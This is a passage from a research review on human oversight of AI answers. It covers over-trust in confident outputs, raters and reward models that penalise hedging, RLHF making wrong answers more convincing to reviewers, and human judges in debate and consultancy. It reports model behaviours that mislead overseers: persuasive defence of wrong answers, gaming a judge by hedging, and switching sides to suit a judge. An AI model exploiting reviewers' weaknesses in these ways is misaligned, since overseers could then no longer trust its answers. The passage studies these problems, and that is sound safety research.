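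The 40% figure probably exaggerates how much confidence reduces effort, because it compares different statements, and those on which the AI is confident may also be easier for people. In a second stage of the experiment, the researchers made a fairer comparison by showing the AI's probability for some statements and hiding it for others. Showing the probability shortened the work by about 7 seconds when the AI put the chance of truth above 75%, and by about 1 second when it put the chance between 25% and 75%. People took about 48 seconds per statement on average without seeing a probability, so the reduction for a confident "true" was roughly a seventh.

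This reduced effort made people's own evidence only slightly worse. The clearest loss was on statements the AI rated very likely false, where people's own evidence alone would have given the right answer about 3 percentage points less often. Overall, seeing the AI's probability raised accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%. Because the AI's probabilities were calibrated, it was mostly sensible for people to spend less time on its confident answers.

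Exaggerating an AI's confidence may help when people give the AI too little weight. Fregosi and colleagues cite an experiment by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) in which it helped under some conditions. But exaggeration also makes the AI's mistakes more persuasive, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that the benefit may fade once people learn that the probabilities are inflated.

Agarwal and colleagues got a better result from confidence-based routing, which uses the AI's answer when its confidence is high and sends the rest to people. Accuracy was 74.9% when people saw the AI's probability on the remaining statements and 74.7% when they did not. The human contribution has since become smaller. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, got 86.4% of the statements right by itself with web search, and the researchers predict that the best combination with people would reach 86.7%.

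### Certainty that people infer

The fact-checkers could see how sure the AI was, but reviewers often have to infer this from how it answers. Clara Colombatto of the University of Waterloo and colleagues asked people to observe decisions by humans or AI systems and judge how confident the decision-maker was. According to a Digital Citizen news article, *People may trust AI too much because it sounds confident*, people took fast answers and easy-looking tasks as signs of confidence in both humans and AI systems.

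People often hesitate when they are unsure, so speed can be a useful clue to their confidence. A chatbot may answer quickly simply because it generates text efficiently, but reviewers who judge it the same way could infer certainty that nobody designed the output to convey. Colombatto's participants rated confidence and did not have to decide whether to accept an answer, so their ratings support the idea that people infer confidence from speed but do not show whether this makes them more likely to accept an answer. A follow-up experiment could vary the delay before the same wrong answer appears and count how many people accept it.

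Reviewers may also respond to features of an explanation that have little to do with how confident it sounds. In the trivia tournament with AI partners, Gor and colleagues found that when teams revised an answer, they cited the AI's confidence score in only 2.2% of decisions and followed agreement between AI systems in 54.8%. Confidence did not strongly predict whether a team switched to the AI's answer.

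To find out what made an explanation convincing, Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of each one and tested how well each feature alone predicted whether the AI was right and whether the players chose its answer. Quotations predicted the players' choices with 70% accuracy, similarity in meaning with 66%, and shared words with 63%. The best predictors of correctness were how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question (76%) and how coherent its reasoning was (72%), both as judged by a language model. Only one feature, whether the explanation tied its answer to evidence, ranked near the top for predicting both correctness and the players' choices.

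In one round, an AI partner agreed with the players' own guess with 95% confidence, while another proposed a different answer with 80% confidence. A player trusted the second partner's quotation more because it came from the text of the question. The team switched to the second partner's answer, which was right. The quotation was a better guide than the percentages in that round, partly because the players could compare it with the question. The Belphin rater had no time to check the AI's quotations against the whole story.

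As with the confidence scores, the tournament can't show cause and effect here. Explanations with quotations may have been better in other ways that the players noticed, so adding a quotation to a wrong answer might not make players accept it.

### The effect of the AI label

People may also defer to a judgment because it comes from an AI, however sure it sounds. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this by changing only the label. Education experts reviewed identical student work with a score that was deliberately too harsh or too lenient and was labeled as coming from a person or an AI. The researchers then measured how far the experts' corrected score still was from an objective rating.

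When the score was too harsh, the experts left a 22% larger error uncorrected if they believed the score came from an AI. For example, if they left an error of 10 marks in a human's score, they would leave one of about 12 in the same score from an AI. When the score was too lenient, the label made no measurable difference. A general tendency to trust machines can't explain this, because it should also have made the experts correct lenient scores less.

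Goulas and colleagues found that experts attributed more ability and responsibility to the AI when its score was harsh, and that these attributions statistically accounted for more than half of the label's effect. The experts may have assumed that a harsh grader had noticed faults that a lenient one would miss. But the researchers randomized the label and the direction of the error, not the experts' opinions of the AI, so the experts might have formed a high opinion of the AI because they had already decided to leave its mark alone.

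This result does not necessarily conflict with the lie-detection experiment, in which people resisted the AI's negative judgments, because the two experiments made different comparisons. Loconte and colleagues compared an AI's accusations with its favorable judgments, and never told participants that a person had made them. Goulas and colleagues compared an AI's harsh scores with a person's. People could be reluctant to accept any accusation and still accept an AI's more readily than a person's. Accusing someone of lying is also more serious than giving an essay a low mark.

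In the medical experiment, everyone who saw an answer knew that it came from an AI, whether it opened with "Yes" or with "I'm not sure". The different effects of hedged and flat answers must therefore come from the wording, not the AI label. The label may have contributed to the large difference between people who saw the AI's answers and those who worked alone.

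## How raters' response to assertive answers enters RLHF

In most of the experiments above, a wrong answer affected only the person who accepted it. When that person is an RLHF rater, the acceptance becomes a training label. If raters score assertive answers too highly, the reward model can learn to reward assertiveness and the language model can learn to produce it, which makes the next reviewer's job harder. Researchers have mostly tested these steps separately, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

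### Errors that raters miss

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether raters notice fewer errors in assertive answers. They had five language models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and explain how to do things. For some answers, they told the model to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and for others "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". They also asked for answers in simple language, in complex language, and, as a baseline, with no style instruction. Raters saw the answers but not the instructions.

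The researchers collected ratings for 1,500 answers. One group of crowdworkers marked errors, including factual errors and inconsistencies with the request, such as a summary that changes a detail of the article. Their guidelines told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. A second group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated how assertive and how complex each answer was. Because a style instruction could also change how many errors an answer actually contained, the researchers labelled 300 answers themselves for each type of error, as a reference.

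| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistencies, crowd | Inconsistencies, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The researchers found about twice as many factual errors in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones, but the crowdworkers reported fewer in the assertive answers. The crowdworkers reported more than half as many errors as the researchers found in the cautious answers, but less than a tenth as many in the assertive ones.

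These fractions are not exact detection rates, because the crowd may have flagged different answers from the ones the researchers flagged. The reference labels cover only about 60 answers for each of the five styles, so the 12.5% and 24.6% amount to roughly 6 and 14 answers with errors, a difference that could be chance. Hosking and colleagues also knew what they were testing, and say their own labels are not strictly unbiased. The crowd's figures cover more answers, and they decrease where the true error rate seems to have stayed level or risen.

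A bigger problem is that the instructions changed more than the tone. The cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. The table excludes refusals, and the researchers report that including them made little difference to their conclusions. But the remaining cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. Some also differed in content. For example, when asked how to make sloe gin, one cautious model wrote that it didn't know much about that and explained ordinary gin instead. Unlike the participants in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, the raters therefore never judged the same answer in two tones. The results show that raters miss more errors when models are told to be assertive, and the wording is a likely reason but not the only possible one.

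Hosking and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.68 between an answer's assertiveness and its overall quality score. This doesn't show that assertiveness raises scores, because a model may write more assertively when it has a good answer, and the cautious instruction produced refusals and evasions that deserve a low score in any tone. The question's wording is another reason for doubt. Raters judged how "assertive and persuasive" each response was, and a rater who found an answer good would probably also call it persuasive.

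### What the labels record

Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each kind of error lowered raters' overall scores, using 900 answers from an earlier part of their study. Refusing a reasonable request lowered scores the most, much more than factual errors or inconsistencies did. A model that guesses when it should decline can therefore gain more from avoiding a refusal than it loses by being wrong.

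DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that RLHF makes models structurally indifferent to truth because it rewards the impression of reliability rather than truth itself. The essay offers no new data, and the regression by Hosking and colleagues suggests a milder conclusion, since factual errors did lower an answer's rating. But raters can penalize only the errors they notice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists time pressure among the common causes of bad labels, since hurried raters may judge by superficial features. It also recommends an "unsure" option, because a forced choice makes a rater's doubt look like a preference.

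Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined whether raters favored confident or hedged texts in four datasets used to train a public reward model. They counted hedges, such as "I'm not sure", and expressions of certainty, such as "I'm certain", in the texts that raters had chosen and rejected. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts expressing certainty. They also preferred plain texts to those expressing certainty.

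So the labels contained a small bias against expressions of doubt and no preference for emphatic certainty. Zhou and colleagues attribute the bias to human raters, but counts alone can't establish that. Writers and models hedge more when they know less, so the hedged texts may have been worse answers. In addition, one of the four datasets is called "Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise", which suggests that some of the preferences did not come from people.

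Developers can also use AI judges, whose labels can favor hedged answers. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined VLFeedback, a widely used set of answers about images that OpenAI's GPT-4V had rated. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. "Appears to be" and its variants occurred 381 times in preferred answers and 206 times in rejected ones. These hedges describe what a picture seems to show rather than admit ignorance, so human raters might not mind them either. Still, the result means that preference data doesn't always penalize hedging.

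The judge's instructions also matter. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt for scoring answers on honesty from 1 to 5. An answer that is confident and entirely wrong gets 1, an unconfident wrong answer gets 2, and "I don't know" gets 3. The prompt counts an answer with no expression of uncertainty as confident, so an entirely wrong answer stated flatly also gets 1. But the scale only works if the judge can tell which answers are wrong, and the crowdworkers failed to do this most often when answers were assertive.

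### Labels that an AI has already filled in

Some raters start from a label that an AI has proposed. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen presented the AI's value as a flat assertion, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had written the values attributed to the AI. The results cover seven tables per person, four of them paired with a wrong value.

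Half of the participants had to supply the correct value whenever they rejected the AI's. They rejected fewer of the AI's values than the others did, both correct and incorrect. Overall accuracy was 68% with this requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors. The extra work therefore made people more willing to accept the AI's values, but not noticeably better or worse at telling correct values from incorrect ones.

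Mistakes of this kind harm training more than the same number of random errors would. Random errors by different raters partly cancel out across a large dataset, but errors that raters adopt from an AI all go in the same direction. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work that found errors in pre-filled labels to be more systematic than errors in ordinary ones. A model trained on pre-filled labels can learn the first AI's mistakes as if people had confirmed them.

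The kind of error made a large difference. People caught 82% of values with a mistyped or invented figure and about 77% of values copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of values that looked right but broke the rules for what counted as a company's emissions, even though every screen showed those rules. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants didn't help, and neither did starting with three wrong values in a row, which might have put people on their guard.

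People who had expressed more negative attitudes to AI in a survey a week earlier were more accurate, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong values. Fewer than half of the participants had taken the survey, and the rest performed much like the AI enthusiasts. Beck and colleagues didn't vary how confident the AI seemed, so their experiment can't show whether a hedge would have led to more corrections. It does show that raters can accept a wrong label for reasons unrelated to tone, such as the effort of replacing it.

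### How reward models score confidence

In the usual method, developers adjust a reward model until the difference between two answers' scores predicts which one raters picked:

P(raters pick A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the formula predicts that raters will split evenly between them. If A leads by 2 points, it predicts that raters will pick A about 88% of the time. The formula has no term for accuracy, so if raters pick assertive answers more often than their content deserves, those answers' scores rise.

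Zhou and colleagues tested OpenAssistant's open reward model, which was trained on the four datasets. They paired questions about capital cities with openings such as "I think it's" and compared the scores. The model favored plain statements with no expression of confidence or doubt, which averaged 4.03. Emphatic statements averaged 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86, so adding "I'm certain" lowered the score a little over half as much as adding a hedge.

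The penalty for hedging looks far larger than the bias in the labels. Under the formula, a lead of 5.89 points means that raters would be expected to pick the plain statement over the hedged one 99.7% of the time, but plain texts had only a 9% advantage in the datasets. This suggests that a reward model can turn a slight tendency among raters into a heavy penalty, though the comparison is rough because short answers about capitals are unlike most of the training texts.

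In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested stated confidence instead of wording. They took pairs of answers from a standard test for reward models and added a confidence score to each answer, either high (7 to 10 out of 10) or low (0 to 3). The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the high-confidence copy of an answer than to the low-confidence copy, both for good answers and for bad ones that raters had rejected. When a good answer had a low confidence score and a bad one had a high score, the models ranked the bad answer first much more often than they had without the scores.

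Raters probably didn't directly teach the reward models to prefer high confidence scores. Leng and colleagues point out that reward-model training data generally contains no stated confidence scores, so raters had few chances to choose between "Confidence: 9" and "Confidence: 2". The reward models may have generalized from hedged wording to numbers, or the preference may come from the text used to train the underlying language models.

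These tests used reward models from 2024 or earlier. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) repeated them in *One Bias After Another* on four newer models, one of which had led a major reward-model leaderboard, and on the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had tested. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" on questions in mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. A sensible reward model would rank an unhedged right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and an unhedged wrong answer.

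None of the five models did this reliably. When only the right answer was hedged, the rate at which the four newer models scored it above the wrong one fell by 22.6 to 30.6 percentage points. The older model's rate fell by only 9.4 points, but it was already close to chance on several tests, so it had less room to fall. Comparing hedged and unhedged wrong answers directly avoids this problem. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the older model scored the hedged version higher 38% of the time. The three newer models from the Skywork family did so 2% to 6% of the time, and the fourth, from the Allen Institute for AI, did so 28% of the time. On another set of questions, the Allen Institute's model favored the hedged wrong answer 63% of the time, so the bias also depends on the material.

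The newer reward models did somewhat better with confidence levels. Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and checked whether a reward model favored higher levels on the questions where it had identified the right answer. The correlation was 0.35 for the best model and close to zero for the worst. Some current reward models therefore match confidence to accuracy slightly, but the penalty for hedging that Zhou and colleagues found persists and appears to be stronger.

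*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) attributes the penalty to human raters, citing Zhou and colleagues, Hosking and colleagues, and a 2026 study by Ibrahim and colleagues. That is plausible, but Fein and colleagues tested finished reward models and did not compare them with their training labels. The models could have acquired part of the penalty in other ways, as seems to have happened with stated confidence.

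### What the trained model learns

A language model trained against such a reward should express less doubt. Zhou and colleagues compared versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 before and after RLHF, using prompts that asked the model to express its level of certainty. The versions without RLHF hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while the versions with RLHF expressed certainty more often. This happened even though neither the labels nor the reward model favored emphatic language, because the prompts ruled out plain statements, which score best, and emphatic answers score higher than hedges. Without such prompts, the models mostly answered plainly, and only about 5% of their answers indicated a level of confidence.

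Leng and colleagues found a similar change in stated confidence. On a test of common-sense questions, models gave a fairly wide range of confidence scores before RLHF, but mostly scores near the top of the scale afterwards. Hosking and colleagues had earlier found that Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same level of quality. This is weaker evidence because the two models differed in many other ways, and Command's developers had also used preference scores, though in a different kind of training. RLHF can also make models more cautious in some respects. With no style instruction, Llama 2 answered the question about sloe gin by warning that making it might be illegal, while Command gave a recipe.

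Comparing models before and after RLHF can't show that the reward model's bias caused the change, because RLHF changes many things at once. Leng and colleagues came closer by correcting the bias and seeing what happened. They did this in two ways:

- In calibrated reward modeling, they gave the reward model extra training on answers with confidence scores attached. For an answer that raters had chosen, the copy with high confidence should score higher. For an answer that raters had rejected, the copy with low confidence should score higher.
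- In calibrated reward calculation, they left the reward model alone and adjusted its score during training. They removed the confidence score from the answer, had the reward model score the rest, and compared the result with a running average of recent rewards.

The formula for the adjusted reward is:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Here r is the score without the confidence statement, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. Higher stated confidence raises the adjusted score only when the answer is better than average. Suppose the average is 1. A good answer with r = 3 scores 4.6 if the model states 90% confidence and 1.4 if it states 10%. A poor answer with r = −1 scores −2.6 at 90% confidence and 0.6 at 10%.

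The results below are for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, answering the common-sense questions without writing out its reasoning. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The last column measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Training | Calibration error (points) | Accuracy | Separation |
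|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 20.8 | 71.8% | 0.59 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 17.3 | 76.4% | 0.58 |
| RLHF with requests for confidence, ordinary reward model | 22.2 | 77.5% | 0.51 |
| The same requests, retrained reward model | 12.1 | 77.1% | 0.56 |
| RLHF with requests for confidence, adjusted reward | 4.6 | 77.0% | 0.58 |

The third and fourth rows are the most informative because they differ only in the reward model. Retraining the reward model cut calibration error by about 10 points with almost no loss of accuracy, which is good evidence that a reward model's bias passes into the trained model's stated confidence. Ordinary RLHF was less harmful here than Leng and colleagues' general description suggests, since calibration error fell from 20.8 to 17.3 points as accuracy improved.

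The corrections mainly lowered the model's confidence overall, and neither made its stated confidence much more useful for finding errors. The separation scores stayed between 0.51 and 0.59, so a reviewer who used stated confidence to decide which answers to check would have done little better than chance. The same model got only about 12% of school mathematics problems right when it had to solve them without reasoning, and its calibration error on them stayed above 80 points even with the corrections.

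The corrections also depend on the raters. Leng and colleagues present it as an advantage that their methods rely on raters' preferences instead of additional correct answers. If raters chose a wrong answer because it sounded sure, calibrated reward modeling teaches the reward model that high confidence in that answer was appropriate.

Fein and colleagues tried a different correction that also leaves the labels unchanged. They compared a reward model's internal activity on hedged and unhedged versions of the same answers, found the average direction of the difference, and removed the activity along that direction before the model computed its score. The hedge penalty fell from 22.6 points or more to under 2 in the newer models, and average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. They did not train a language model with the corrected scores, so the effect on its wording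 is unknown. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that correcting one bias in a reward model can redirect training towards another.

### Training on checkable answers

For mathematics, programming and other tasks with checkable answers, developers can replace raters' opinions with an automatic check and reward the model when its final answer passes. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Because the check doesn't depend on tone, a wrong answer stated assertively gets no more reward than a hedged wrong answer.

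This removes the raters' bias but doesn't give the model a reason to admit doubt. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, "I don't know" earns the same as a mistake, and even a guess with a 1% chance of success is worth making. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes the result as a model that always answers, and proposes a reward with three levels: 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong one. A model that is right with probability p expects to earn this by answering:

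p − λ(1 − p)

The expected reward for answering is above zero only when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, confidence must be above 50%. With λ = 100, which the paper suggests for medical diagnosis, it must be above 99%. The ordinary reward is the case λ = 0, where any confidence above zero is enough.

The three-level reward teaches a model when to abstain, but not how assertively to word the answers it gives. A model trained this way could still present an answer it is 60% sure of as settled fact.

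Rewarding caution can lead models to hedge too much. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a method for training image-captioning models with a judge that compares the factual claims in different captions. A model could game the judge by hedging everything, so the method reduces the reward when a caption has more hedges than its allowance, which grows with the caption's length. Each extra hedge multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five reduce it to about 61%. The penalty depends on the number of hedges, not on whether the doubt was justified, so it could also discourage a model from hedging honestly about a blurred photograph.

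### The effect on the next reviewer

Wen and colleagues, whose study supplied the Belphin example, tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to reject. For reading-comprehension questions, they trained Llama 2 against two reward models. One was trained on people's untimed judgments of arguments about similar questions, and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they trained a different 7-billion-parameter model and, instead of using a learned reward model, rewarded programs that passed the benchmark's two simplest tests. They chose this rule because people in the pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

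They then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers and 10 students to judge the programs, using 250 questions for each task. The reviewers didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, and nobody saw the same question twice. The researchers used only the questions that both versions of the model got wrong to compare false acceptance rates fairly.

| Task and reward | False acceptance before RLHF | False acceptance after RLHF | Rise in overall approval (points) |
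|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 |

The models' correctness barely changed, so most of the extra approval did not reflect better answers. Reviewers put in at least as much effort as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions with both versions of the model, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). Error rates rose for between 71% and 90% of reviewers, depending on the set-up, so the result was not due to a few gullible people.

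The study measures how convincing the answers became overall, not how assertive they became. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the wording separately, and RLHF can change an answer's content, structure and evidence along with its tone. The programming result shows that answers can become more convincing even when training doesn't reward assertiveness. The reward there depended only on passing two tests, so it couldn't have favored confident wording, yet false acceptance rose by 18.3 points. Assertiveness may have contributed to the rise on the reading questions, but the figures don't show how much.

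Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, measured by the full set of tests or the known answers. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled reviewers far less often. This supports the view that the harm came from the gap between the reward and the truth, not from reinforcement learning itself. It is also the most direct evidence that checkable answers help the next reviewer, although the models were small and are now old.

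If reviewers' approvals became labels for another round of RLHF, the effect could compound. Of every 100 wrong programs, about 48 would be labeled correct in the new data, compared with 30 before the first round. Wen and colleagues didn't run a second round, so their results don't show whether the errors would keep growing or level off.

Zhou and colleagues tested more directly how people respond when a model stops hedging. They showed 25 people the openings of an AI's answers to difficult questions about capital cities and asked whether they would rely on the AI or look the answer up. People relied on it about 90% of the time when it expressed certainty, and almost as often when it made a plain statement. When it hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. The reward model therefore gave its highest scores to plain statements, which people rarely chose to check.

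In a longer version, groups of 25 people played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether the AI had been right. When the AI's confidence always matched its accuracy, people made the best choice in 97% of rounds. Another group saw an AI that was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 rounds and well calibrated after that. They made the best choice in 76% of the early rounds and only 86% of the later ones. A group that saw five correct answers with unnecessary hedging recovered to 98%. The groups were small, and the researchers had dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of players to exclude careless ones, but the results suggest that a period of overconfidence can do more lasting harm than one of excessive doubt.

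RLHF may remove hedges that can be valuable to a reviewer. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested hedges added to exactly those turns in which an AI partner was wrong. People's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of right ones hardly changed. No real system can detect exactly when it is wrong, so the study also tested hedges placed according to the AI's own uncertainty, 69% of which fell on wrong turns. Acceptance of hedged wrong turns fell from 57% to 41%, which could have been due to chance, and acceptance of hedged right turns fell from 87% to 49%.

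## Judges in debate and consultancy

Hedges can warn a reviewer about a doubtful answer only if the AI includes them. In debate, the AI's opponent has an incentive to point out its mistakes and can argue just as confidently for the other answer, so debate doesn't depend on the AI admitting doubt.

Suppose an assertive tone doubles the odds a judge gives to an answer, whether the answer is right or wrong. A consultant argues assertively for a wrong answer that the judge would think 40% likely from the arguments alone, which is odds of 2 to 3. Its tone raises the odds to 4 to 3, or 57%, and she accepts the answer. In a debate, an equally assertive opponent halves the odds again:

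(2/3) × 2 × (1/2) = 2/3

In a debate, the two tones cancel out and leave the judge to decide on the arguments only if both debaters sound equally sure. Language models may tend to, since they are often overconfident about their own side. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) reports that their average confidence in winning was about 73%, although two opponents' chances can't average more than 50%. But a model's estimate of its chances is not the same as the tone of its arguments, and a debater that admits a weakness could still lose to one that admits nothing.

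### Assigned and open consultancy

Without an opponent, everything depends on how well the judge can tell the consultant's right answers from its wrong ones. In assigned consultancy, the standard version, half of the assigned answers are right, so the judge's accuracy is:

accuracy = ½ × [P(accept | right) + 1 − P(accept | wrong)]

When the AI consultant is assigned the correct answer half the time, a judge who always believes it scores 50%. In open consultancy, where the AI defends the answer it prefers, the same judge scores whatever the AI would score alone. If the AI is right 75% of the time, a judge who always defers to it also scores 75%, which can look like good judgment. Results from open consultancy should therefore be compared with the AI's own accuracy.

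Assigned consultancy gives researchers many wrong answers to study, but the AI may defend them less convincingly than it would defend its own mistakes. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. Open consultancy avoids this problem, but the AI's choice of answer can depend on its audience. In the same study, models became much more likely to switch sides when given a description of a judge whose outlook conflicted with the side they had first chosen.

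### Judges who know the AI is usually right

An experiment by Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave reason for optimism about unaided judges. People who could chat with a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone, and the researchers suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. But when Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the transcripts, they found that on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, people sent more messages on questions they got wrong (5.60 on average) than on questions they got right (4.52). People did best when they sent no messages. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

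Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30 questions out of 100, and the model gets 70% of the other 70 right. By deferring on those 70, the person scores 79 without detecting any of the model's mistakes. The advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows. The message counts are only weak evidence for this explanation, because harder questions may take longer to discuss. The pattern didn't appear on a reading test where people had no time to read the whole story and so had little knowledge of their own to contribute.

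For their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose topics that few people know. Each of 192 participants answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. They gave a probability for each answer, questioned GPT-3.5 freely, and then revised their probability. Participants knew that the AI was right most of the time but not always. When the researchers had asked it the questions directly beforehand, it had answered exactly three of each participant's four correctly.

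Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards, still below the 75% they would have scored by adopting the AI's direct answers. They moved towards those answers even when the answers were wrong, by an average of 0.80 in log-odds, compared with 1.51 when the answers were right. Someone who initially gave the AI's answer a 50% chance of being right would end at about 69% if it was wrong and 82% if it was right.

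Participants' skill partly explains the smaller movement towards wrong answers. They correctly rejected the AI's direct answer in 72 of the 192 cases where it was wrong. In 40 of these, they caught the AI contradicting itself or pieced together the right answer from its replies. But in 20 others, the AI had switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that is consistently wrong.

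Half of the participants read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation, which amounts to a one-turn debate. Jain and colleagues also tried this format with fact-checkers.

| Measure | No prepared arguments | Arguments for both answers |
|---|---|---|
| Movement towards the AI's direct answer (log-odds) | 1.60 | 1.07 |
| Final accuracy | 69% | 73% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.329 | 0.376 |

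People who read both arguments moved less towards the AI's answer than the other group did and were more accurate when the AI was wrong, though Recchia and colleagues had not planned the second comparison. Overall, the people who read both arguments did not improve significantly more than the other group, and their Brier score, which measures the error in people's probabilities, was worse. The researchers explain that the other group deferred more confidently to an AI that was usually right, so the high probabilities they gave usually improved their score. With a less accurate AI, the same confidence would have made their score worse. Reading both arguments made people more cautious, which helped little on average when the AI was right 75% of the time.

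### More research, more confidence in wrong answers

People might have struggled to find the AI's mistakes because they lacked time and outside sources. So for their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Participants gave a probability first on their own, then after reading an answer and explanation by GPT-4, and finally after the research. GPT-4 had chosen which answer to defend and was right 75% of the time. One group also received a list of questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research.

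After the research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers than they had been after just reading them, even when the answers were wrong. This also happened in a second wave of the experiment, which paid a $15 bonus for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports existing beliefs. They suggest that people became more confident in the AI's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims.

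One of the questions shows how this could happen. Participants had to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". GPT-4 went through the sentence phrase by phrase, explained that one version used a word for crying and the other a word for screaming, and stated flatly that the first was correct. A participant who looked up the two words and found that GPT-4 had translated them correctly might then trust the whole explanation, including any parts they hadn't checked.

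The research guide didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. Experts thought only about 40% of its questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Someone who always followed GPT-4 would have scored 75%. The scores of people who saw GPT-4's answers clustered near that figure, with a standard deviation of 4 to 6 points, as they would if people often deferred to it.

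Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answers. They averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main experiment, and two scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small to show that GPT-4's answers lowered good researchers' scores. On average, people made about as many mistakes without the AI, so misleading or confusing sources, rather than the AI, may explain some of the growing confidence in wrong answers.

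These experiments measured the judges' confidence but did not vary the AI's. Participants might have deferred to GPT-4 just as much if it had hedged, because they already knew that it was usually right.

### Debate against a single consultant

The best-known result in favor of debate comes from Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that only the AI systems could read. A tool marked each quotation as verified if it appeared in the story. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after assigned consultancy, compared with 60% without AI help.

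Khan and colleagues also made the AI systems more persuasive by generating several arguments at a time and having another model select the most convincing. Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were, because persuasiveness helped consultants defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones. However, the judge in these tests was GPT-4-Turbo, and AI judges don't always respond to debate as people do. The models are also old, and the stories suited debate unusually well because a judge could trust a verified quotation without trusting the debater.

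People often have opinions on a question before an AI argues about it. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics to judge factual claims about the disease. GPT-4o served as the debaters and consultants, citing sources and answering the judges' questions over three rounds. Judges' accuracy rose by 6.9 percentage points in debate, from 63.2% to 70.1%, and fell by 1.3 points in consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0% (figures are rounded).

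The small overall change in consultancy hides large changes in both directions:

| Judge's first answer | Consultant's answer | Sessions | Judge right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 74.7% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

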